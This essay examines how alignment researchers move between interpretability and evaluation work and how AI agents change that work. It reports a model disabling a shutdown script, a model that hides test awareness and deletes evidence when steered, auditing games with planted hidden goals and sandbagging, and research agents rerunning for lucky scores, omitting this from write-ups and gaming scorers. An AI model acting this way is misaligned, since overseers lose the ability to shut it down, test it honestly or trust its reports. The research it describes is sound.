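| Hoogland | Deceptive AI stream | Interpretability | 2022–23 | Contacts from MATS | Singular learning theory |

The last two columns are partly inferences from what these people worked on, because the people themselves say far more about why they moved than about what they had to learn. If learning a new agenda had taken a year, at least some of them would probably have complained, and none did. This is only weak evidence that the learning was manageable, because people use professional profiles to list achievements and rarely describe months of confusion in them.

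The reasons they do give make the moves harder to interpret. Tan's main problem was motivation, and Barnes moved because a question seemed important. Both moves could have happened whether their skills transferred well or badly. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who never moves to evaluations may simply prefer interpretability.

### Mentors, friends and vacancies

Personal ties explain several of the moves at least as well as similar skills do. Treutlein and Panickssery both joined the company where their former mentor works. In MATS's first alumni survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme, and 54% had met a mentor or adviser. One respondent was about to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms.

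Employers reinforce this pattern by relying heavily on their experience of working with a candidate. In the 2025 interviews by MATS, they gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and much more to detailed assessments from safety researchers they knew. An evaluator with a friend on an interpretability team may therefore get a chance to learn on the job, while an equally skilled evaluator without such a friend may not get an interview. Comparing the two would make the effect of an introduction look like a difference in their ability to transfer skills.

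The growth of evaluations also attracted people. Six of the ten people in the table moved into evaluations or closely related work, all of them at METR, Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute. These organisations began in 2022 and 2023 and needed staff when almost nobody had years of experience testing language models for dangerous abilities, so a newcomer from interpretability had few specialists to compete with. The same move could be harder in 2026, even if it required the same skills.

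Nanda describes this effect in his own career. He told 80,000 Hours that in a small, fast-growing field a person can quickly become one of the most experienced, in ways "not actually that related to how good you are". He joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's leader stepped down a few months later and he took over. He attributes most of his success to luck. How fast someone rises after changing agenda is therefore a poor measure of how much skill they brought.

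### The moves that nobody writes about

People who moved successfully are much easier to find than people who didn't. MATS uses the profiles on its homepage to attract applicants, and a fellow who spent a year failing at interpretability is unlikely to appear there. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of moves that succeed, a the chance that a successful move leaves a public account, and b the same chance for a failed one. The success rate among visible moves is then

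sa/(sa + (1 − s)b).

Suppose 60% of successful moves leave a visible account and only 5% of failed ones do. Successes will then make up 84% of the visible accounts if 30% of moves succeed, and 97% if 70% do. In ten accounts, that means about eight successes or nearly ten, so a reader could hardly tell from a table as short as the one above whether most moves in the field fail or succeed.

David Matolcsi has written one of the few accounts of a bad fit. He spent 15 months at ARC Theory, a theoretical alignment research group, and kept working there while doubting its approach. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he concludes that either the direction is unsound or he still misunderstands some of the basics after more than a year, and that his work there was unproductive in either case. He also describes "intense shame" at the thought of readers asking why he stayed, which probably keeps others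 from publishing similar accounts. His case shows how long someone can work in an area without being able to tell whether the problem is the agenda or their own understanding. Because it concerns theory, it isn't evidence about moves between the four experimental agendas.

Two respondents to MATS's first alumni survey described less dramatic drawbacks. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, which had harder technical problems. The other felt they would have spent more time learning to code if they had not attended. Neither said they had changed agenda, but both described how time spent on one kind of work left less for skills that another kind needs.

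Better evidence would come from people who did not choose to move, like the scientists in the pivot-penalty study who had built on papers that were later retracted. In alignment research, the nearest equivalent is a team whose leaders change its agenda, so that even members who would never have applied for the new work have to learn it.

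## What happened when interpretability researchers took up evaluation problems?

Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed its agenda during 2025 and explained why that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. It now picks problems it thinks matter for the safety of very capable AI, whether or not the work looks like interpretability, and evaluators would normally work on several of those problems. The team believes that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes carry over well to problems outside their old field.

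Although a whole team changed direction, this is a weak test of that claim, because the team chose problems that suited its members and gave no figures for how long they took to become good at them.

### The months spent on sparse autoencoders

At one stage Google DeepMind's team had two main goals, to scale sparse autoencoders up to larger models and to do basic science on them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. The hope is that each direction, or feature, matches one concept that a person can name. From an activation h it computes

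f = ReLU(Wh + b), and then ĥ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of the long list f is zero. Each column of D is one direction, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h. In the basic version, training adjusts W, b, D and c to make

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets how much it counts. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts for which its number in f is highest.

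The team judged its autoencoders by how little error they made at a given level of sparsity. Zero error would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much it was worth to reduce error without eliminating it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests why. It tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

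Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues eventually tested their autoencoders on a task that anyone could score. The task was to detect user messages with harmful intent, including messages disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training data. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in that data. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with different disguises.

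An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar messages. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data at all. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to outperform the ordinary probe. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

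The autoencoders did help expose differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which the team cleaned up before the comparison. That cleanup may have helped the plain probe more than the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods also did about as well as autoencoders at finding such accidental patterns.

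Nanda says he changed his mind because several practical tests had failed, known defects were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived, rather than because of any single experiment. The team dropped most basic research on autoencoders but kept using them to discover things nobody had thought to look for. It turned to comparing models before and after training, and to studying model organisms of deception and models that reason before they answer.

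Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from the detection experiment. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might have lost, because the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He would count the result against interpretability in general, at least for this kind of task, which is a harsher verdict than the team's.

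### A task first, then the simplest method

Under the new rules, a project needs a distant goal and a proxy task, meaning something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently in tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers may still follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, but then they look for a task that would confirm what they think they've found.

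The other rule, like Perez's, is to try easy methods first. For this team, those methods include rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and simple probes.

The team applied this to a model that resisted being switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal, with a warning that the system would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which of two instructions came first. When the researchers added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. (Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even then.)

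This is good evidence that interpretability researchers can do evaluation work. It doesn't show that their interpretability training helped, because an evaluator could have done every step.

The team lists five advantages it thinks interpretability researchers bring to other safety problems. The last column below is a judgement based on what evaluators usually do.

| Advantage | Example from the team | Would a good evaluator already have it? |
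|---|---|---|
| Working with a model's internals | Steering a model away from thinking it is in a test | Usually not |
| Deep investigation of one behaviour | Confirming suspected misbehaviour | Partly |
| Scientific mindset | Asking whether a model's deception is malicious | Yes |
| Qualitative insight into single cases | Explaining why a model resists shutdown | Often, from reading transcripts |
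| Discovery without a hypothesis | Finding that models represent whether they know facts about a name | Rarely |

Only the first and last clearly belong to interpretability. The team concedes that the scientific mindset is "hardly unique", although it thinks this mindset is more common in interpretability than among people who build frontier models. It also suspects that safety researchers who like empirical science were more likely to choose interpretability. If so, part of what looks like transferred skill is a trait these researchers already had.

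Still, the team has a good argument that skills transfer here. Designing a fair patching experiment and looking for the smallest prompt change that alters a model's behaviour both require thinking about what else could explain the result. Psychologists who study transfer would call this near transfer.

### Zero per cent, then eight

The team's main example comes from other researchers' work. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran the model on 100 honeypot scenarios. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, and in more than 80% it remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how interpretability researchers followed this up.

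The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the model, then compared a version from early in the later stage of training with the final one. On several misalignment tests, a feature for fake or suspicious content was among the ten whose activation had increased most. The final model seemed to represent the test scenarios as artificial more strongly than the earlier version did.

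Next they collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one that said the assistant was in a simulated test and one that described an ordinary conversation. For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's activations at the last token from the other's.

The researchers then ran the honeypots again, steering the model away from one direction at a time. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less. With the most effective one, the model took misaligned actions in 8–9% of scenarios. With most of the others, the rate was either 1–5% or zero.

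In one scenario, the model is a company's assistant that has been leaking techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a log. Without intervention, the model refused to delete it. With the testing direction subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that the model can recognise a test without saying so.

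As a control, the researchers also subtracted ten random autoencoder features. These reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misaligned actions, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the same results. The control suits the chosen autoencoder directions best, because the researchers gave them the same length as the random ones. The directions from prompt pairs had other lengths, and according to Google DeepMind's team, one of the prompt-pair directions worked best.

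The 8% itself is less certain than it sounds. If steering made no difference, each of eight changed outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go the same way with probability

2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008.

But the researchers tried 14 directions and adjusted their strength to get large effects without garbled text. Multiplying the p-value by 14, a cautious correction for picking the best direction, gives 0.11. The comparison with random features is stronger evidence, since some of the chosen directions produced misaligned actions and none of the random features did.

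The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, or one to a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. So Sonnet 4.5 was probably better behaved than its predecessor, but by less than its score of 0% suggested. The steering directions may have captured something closer to ethics as well as recognition of a test. Anthropic couldn't rule this out, although the prompts used to produce the directions didn't mention right or wrong.

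Interpretability contributed the directions, the choice of strength and the random features. Evaluation contributed the scenarios, the scoring, the comparison with an older model and the two further tests that guarded against overstating the result. Working alone, an evaluator would have been left with a suspicious result of zero, and an interpretability researcher would have had no way to measure the direction's effect.

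Google DeepMind's team calls this a project best done by interpretability researchers "despite not being mech interp", because the aim was to control the model rather than understand it. The team also stresses that the best direction needed little machinery. An evaluator could learn to subtract two activations in an afternoon, but would need longer to learn that this was worth trying and that random features were the right control. The autoencoders were also useful. They first showed that recognition was growing, and one of their features was among the two most effective directions in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

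Anthropic has continued to examine models' internals in this way. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

### Games with a planted answer

A team can also test its investigators by giving them a model with a flaw that someone else planted. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal, a form of reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal that goal. Four teams that didn't know the goal investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. With so few teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

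It isn't clear how much interpretability contributed to this success. The investigators received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind's team points out that some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search of the text. Marks agrees that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline.

Human investigators can't play the same game twice, and they vary in skill. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore used an AI agent, which could play it many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, often because it stuck with an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on others.

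Sheshadri and colleagues made a broader comparison using AuditBench, the set of 56 flawed models from 2026. They gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The best three tools, including the raw-text one that ranked first, had no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals helped only on some models. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those with the stronger kind, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

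The agent often had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the known test cases. The autoencoder surfaced features about the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the flaw. Tools could also distract the agent from what it would otherwise have found. Summaries of automated test conversations helped it catch the model that defers to users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but its successes with the model that has strong views on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

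These results suggest that giving an evaluator an interpretability tool isn't enough to give them an interpretability researcher's skill. They don't show how human researchers compare, because a human specialist might use the same tools better than Haiku 4.5 did.

Investigators of any background can fail if the flaw is hard enough to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looked for models that hid their abilities but couldn't reliably tell them from harmless ones, even though it could examine the models' outputs and internals and train them further.

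### One versatile person or several specialists?

A project that combines interpretability and evaluation can succeed without anyone changing fields. Anthropic describes its work on auditing agents as a collaboration between its Alignment Science and Interpretability teams. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 borrowed several scenarios from other parts of the company's assessment. In both cases, specialists on each side seem to have supplied much of what the other lacked.

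Yet a division of labour doesn't show that skills fail to transfer either, because people who could each do the whole job may still split it to save time. Suppose an interpretability researcher needs two days to find a good direction and four to write good scenarios, while an evaluator needs six days for the direction and three for the scenarios. Alone, the interpretability researcher would take six days and the evaluator nine. If each does the part they are faster at, they finish in three.

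Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing who did what. If the person who built the directions also designed the scenarios well, that would be evidence that skills carry over. If each person stayed with the part they knew, the project would show only that the two groups can understand each other, which is still useful and probably easier for people who share tools and statistics.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing one person. A single human, working with an automated auditing agent, identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, and the agent may have supplied skills the human lacked.

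### Does usefulness drive out understanding?

Some interpretability researchers think the new agenda gives up the most important part of the field. A commenter on the announcement argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can know their uses in advance. Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. On this view, researchers who have to show results on a task within two weeks will never attempt such open-ended work.

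Google DeepMind's team accepts that this might be true and says its members disagree about it. It wants some of the field to continue with basic science. But it thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person choosing what to work on should probably pick something more practical. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from modest steps anyway.

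Whether a short deadline does harm depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose one direction in five is good, and that a bad one looks promising after two weeks 10% of the time. If a good one looks promising 60% of the time, a direction that doesn't look promising has only a 10% chance of being good, and switching to a new one would double that chance. If good ones look promising only 15% of the time, the chance is still 19%, so stopping gains almost nothing and loses two weeks of learning.

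Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering work on Sonnet 4.5, has taken up similar problems without adopting the same rules. His team had only five people when the DeepMind team wrote about it. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the question of what a model's assistant character is and went on for a month or two with no clear goal. A strict two-week limit might have ended it before the researchers found a direction that seemed to represent that character. This finding led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the direction would make models harder to manipulate.

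The DeepMind team tells this story itself and replies that Lindsey's team has excellent research taste and early access to new models, where there is more to discover, and that most researchers have neither advantage. That is a fair reason for a newcomer to follow the stricter rules, but a weak one for experienced researchers at a large AI company.

### If simpler methods keep winning

The other objection is that simpler methods tend to beat interpretability on the same task. Linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting harmful intent, semantic search did well in the auditing game, and black-box tools did best on AuditBench. Researchers who work with internals need extra machinery and have to compete with researchers who work without it.

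Google DeepMind's team mostly accepts the evidence. Its answer is to use whatever works and to invent new methods only for tasks where the standard ones have failed. It still values autoencoders for suggesting hypotheses. One reply in the discussion with Marks adds that simple methods may answer most questions about models now but not later.

Marks thinks researchers have often picked the wrong tasks. He expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect data that separates good behaviour from bad. Evaluation awareness is a natural example. Realistic tests are hard to write, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote. An evaluator therefore can't easily create matching scenarios that the model believes are real. Subtracting a direction avoids this problem because it doesn't require such data.

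These replies have different implications for how far skills carry over. If the simplest method works best, an interpretability researcher contributes mainly skills that a good evaluator also has. But an evaluator needs either a specialist or months of learning when a problem can be solved only by studying the model's internals. One researcher who had worked on early autoencoder experiments lost some confidence in interpretability and now does little mechanistic work. That researcher moved to a mixture of both fields, "model internals and evals".

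## Does the shared core still matter when AI agents write the code?

In late 2026, an evaluator who wants to try interpretability can ask an AI agent, a language model that carries out computer tasks by itself, to write the patching code. Experiment code is the largest part of what the agendas share, so the case for a shared core depends partly on how much of that code people still write.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents at the company completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded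 at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better models may not explain the whole rise. If agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, a lab that increases the easier kind from 20% to 60% of its requests will raise its overall success rate from 36% to 57% with the same agents.

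Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic staff merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An outside estimate, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is much lower, putting the company's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI help probably caused most of that increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

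Writing more code may not lead to more experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter reads OpenAI's charts as showing that code and agent use rose sharply while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. If so, something other than writing code now limits research there, perhaps computing power or the time people have to read results.

### Agents that do alignment research

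In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a problem from scalable oversight, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the strong model does only as well as the weak model alone, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five more days, which took a combined 800 hours of agent work and cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

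In a later and broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten flaws in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and submit it for scoring on three to five benchmarks. It never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from it entirely. For all ten flaws, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark.

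For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the flaws. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. If noise alone gives scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it really is. The agents' advantage was mostly that each attempt took very little time, which Perez also values in people.

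Agents do much worse when they have to come up with something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a new technique for training language models. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, or 35% on a generous count, mostly by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique still fell short, so they also had trouble carrying out an idea.

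*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar split. Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both.

In all these cases, agents did well when somebody had already defined success and the agents could measure it quickly. Cotton-Barratt (*Three types of automated alignment work*, 2026) separates empirical alignment research from conceptual research, which includes working out how to measure alignment, and considers the empirical kind the most obvious fit for current agents. The four agendas are empirical, so their shared steps are among the easiest parts of alignment research to automate. Each agenda also has a conceptual part, such as deciding what would count as an explanation of a model's behaviour, and the agendas differ most in that part.

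### Farther apart, but cheaper to cross

Automating code seems to remove most of what the agendas had in common and leave the parts that are least alike. But it also seems to remove one of the main obstacles to moving between them, because an evaluator no longer has to spend weeks learning an unfamiliar library before running a first experiment.

Staff at Anthropic already report something like the second effect. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a 2025 study based on 53 interviews and a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, many said they now took on work outside their speciality, such as back-end engineers building user interfaces. Some also worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise the AI. Anthropic has since described its people as "covering a broader surface". Producing work in another speciality is only weak evidence that someone can do good research there,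 because a broken user interface is easier to notice than a probe that detects the wrong thing.

The invented working hours used earlier to compare the agendas illustrate the first conclusion. Suppose agents cut experiment code from four hours to one in every agenda, and nothing else changes. For interpretability and evaluations, the dot product falls from 21 to 6 and the lengths become √19 and √27, so the distance is

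1 − 6/√(19 × 27) = 0.74,

up from 0.44. The other pairs also move apart:

| Pair of agendas | Four hours of code | One hour of code |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and evaluations | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability and oversight | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Evaluations and model organisms | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Interpretability and model organisms | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Model organisms and oversight | 0.17 | 0.33 |
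| Evaluations and oversight | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Evaluations and oversight stay close because both still involve a lot of work on prompts and graders.

The 0.74 doesn't settle the matter, because the week has shrunk from ten hours to seven and the answer depends on how people spend the other three. If researchers in both agendas spend them checking agents' work, and checking is the same skill in both, the distance is 0.53. If checking an activation analysis and checking an evaluation are different skills, it is 0.81. If each person spends the three hours on their own speciality, it is 0.85. The research group Epoch AI, which published Owen and Bye's study, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A survey of how long researchers in each agenda spend on those tasks could replace the invented hours with real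 data.

Distance also doesn't measure how long the unfamiliar parts take to learn. Suppose that learning interpretability from scratch takes 12 weeks for coding experiments in general, four weeks for the tools that read and change activations, and eight weeks for methods such as choosing the right baseline. An evaluator already has the general coding skill and so needs only 12 weeks, half the 24 that an outsider needs.

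If agents cut the time spent learning general coding and the tools to a quarter, the evaluator needs nine weeks instead of 12. The outsider's time falls further, from 24 weeks to 12, so the evaluator's experience now saves a quarter of the time instead of half. Agents therefore make it easier to change agenda but also reduce transfer, because anyone with a subscription can now get part of what the evaluator used to bring. A programme that wants people to move around the field should welcome this, but it should worry an evaluator who hoped for an advantage over outsiders.

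### Whether people still need to code by hand

Someone who never writes the code may find it harder to learn the methods in those eight weeks. In early 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. They averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding bugs.

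With groups of this size, the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The effect probably depends on how people use the assistant. Participants who asked it to explain concepts did much better than those who had it write everything, but they chose how to use it, and the more curious or more able participants may have asked more questions. The trial also tested people right after a short session, so it didn't measure how a year of working with agents affects a researcher.

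ARENA used to recommend doing its exercises without AI code completion, because writing out the matrix multiplications inside attention teaches how a model works. When the new exercises came out in early 2026, their author still saw some value in this but leaned towards telling more learners to use language models to get through the material faster, and to complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

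This advice can be sound even if the trial is right. A learner who retains three-quarters as much from each exercise still retains more per hour if the exercises take less than three-quarters of the time. The assistant in the trial didn't save nearly that much time, but the agents available by the end of 2026 probably do. However, if the missing quarter is the ability to find bugs, doing more exercises won't make up for it.

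Employers have seen problems when engineers skip that stage. Those who spoke to MATS Research in late 2025 said that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers notice when generated code is poorly designed and tell the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accept "spaghetti code" that somebody later has to rewrite. These are impressions from interviews, and the tools have improved a good deal since.

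If the impression is right, agents may widen the differences in coding skill between researchers, though nobody has measured whether they widen or narrow them. In the earlier example of a selective fellowship, halving the spread in coding skill cut the correlation between two agendas from 0.5 to 0.2. Agents would have the same effect if they halved the spread. If they doubled it instead, because the best coders gained most, the correlation would rise to 0.8.

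### What people still have to judge

Perez gives implementation speed 45% of the weight in judging a collaborator. If agents made everyone equally fast, speed would no longer distinguish between candidates. Getting things to work would then make up 45% of the remaining weight, and direction would rise from 20% to 36%. Most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed similarly thought that Connectors, the people who start new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years.

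People may not stay better than agents at choosing research directions for long. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken an unhelpful path, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when the human chose badly, this doesn't show that models choose better in general, but the improvement between the two models is probably real. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference. In The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's interviews, staff criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop",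 but one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

Checking an agent's work looks like a safer skill to develop, because it determines whether delegation saves time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and the researcher redoes every failure by hand. If checking takes half an hour, the expected total is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of nearly a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, the total is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

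Accuracy matters at least as much as speed. If every failure looks like a success at first and a researcher misses one failure in 20, about 6% of the results they accept will be wrong, compared with 37% for a researcher who misses half. An evaluator who is new to interpretability could easily miss half, because they may have working code but not know which control it lacks.

Some of the errors are also harder to find than honest mistakes. In Owen and Bye's study, both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores, although their reasoning acknowledged that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A person had to check every result. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and 26 of those involved repeats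 of this kind. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but an AI monitor searched for the cheating, so the count includes only the cases it detected.

Scores can also reveal answers. If a scoring service reports accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an agent can change one answer, resubmit, and learn from the rise or fall whether the new answer is right. With enough submissions, it can recover the whole answer key without solving any of the questions. Anthropic had allowed unlimited submissions in the April study and found that a cap stopped the agents from gaming the score only when it was as tight as around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score.

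The defences come from the shared core. A researcher can retrain the winning method several times with new random seeds, test it on questions the agent has never been scored on, and require a description of the method before any results are in, as Chen and colleagues did. Someone who learned these checks while working on evaluations can use them in any research agenda.

But these defences only work when the score they protect is trustworthy. An agent told to find the direction with the largest effect on a model's answer will probably find one with a larger effect than the whole activation, as trained directions already do. That effect will hold on fresh data and with every random seed, and the agent won't have cheated. The problem is the request itself, so the person making it has to know enough interpretability to ask for something else.
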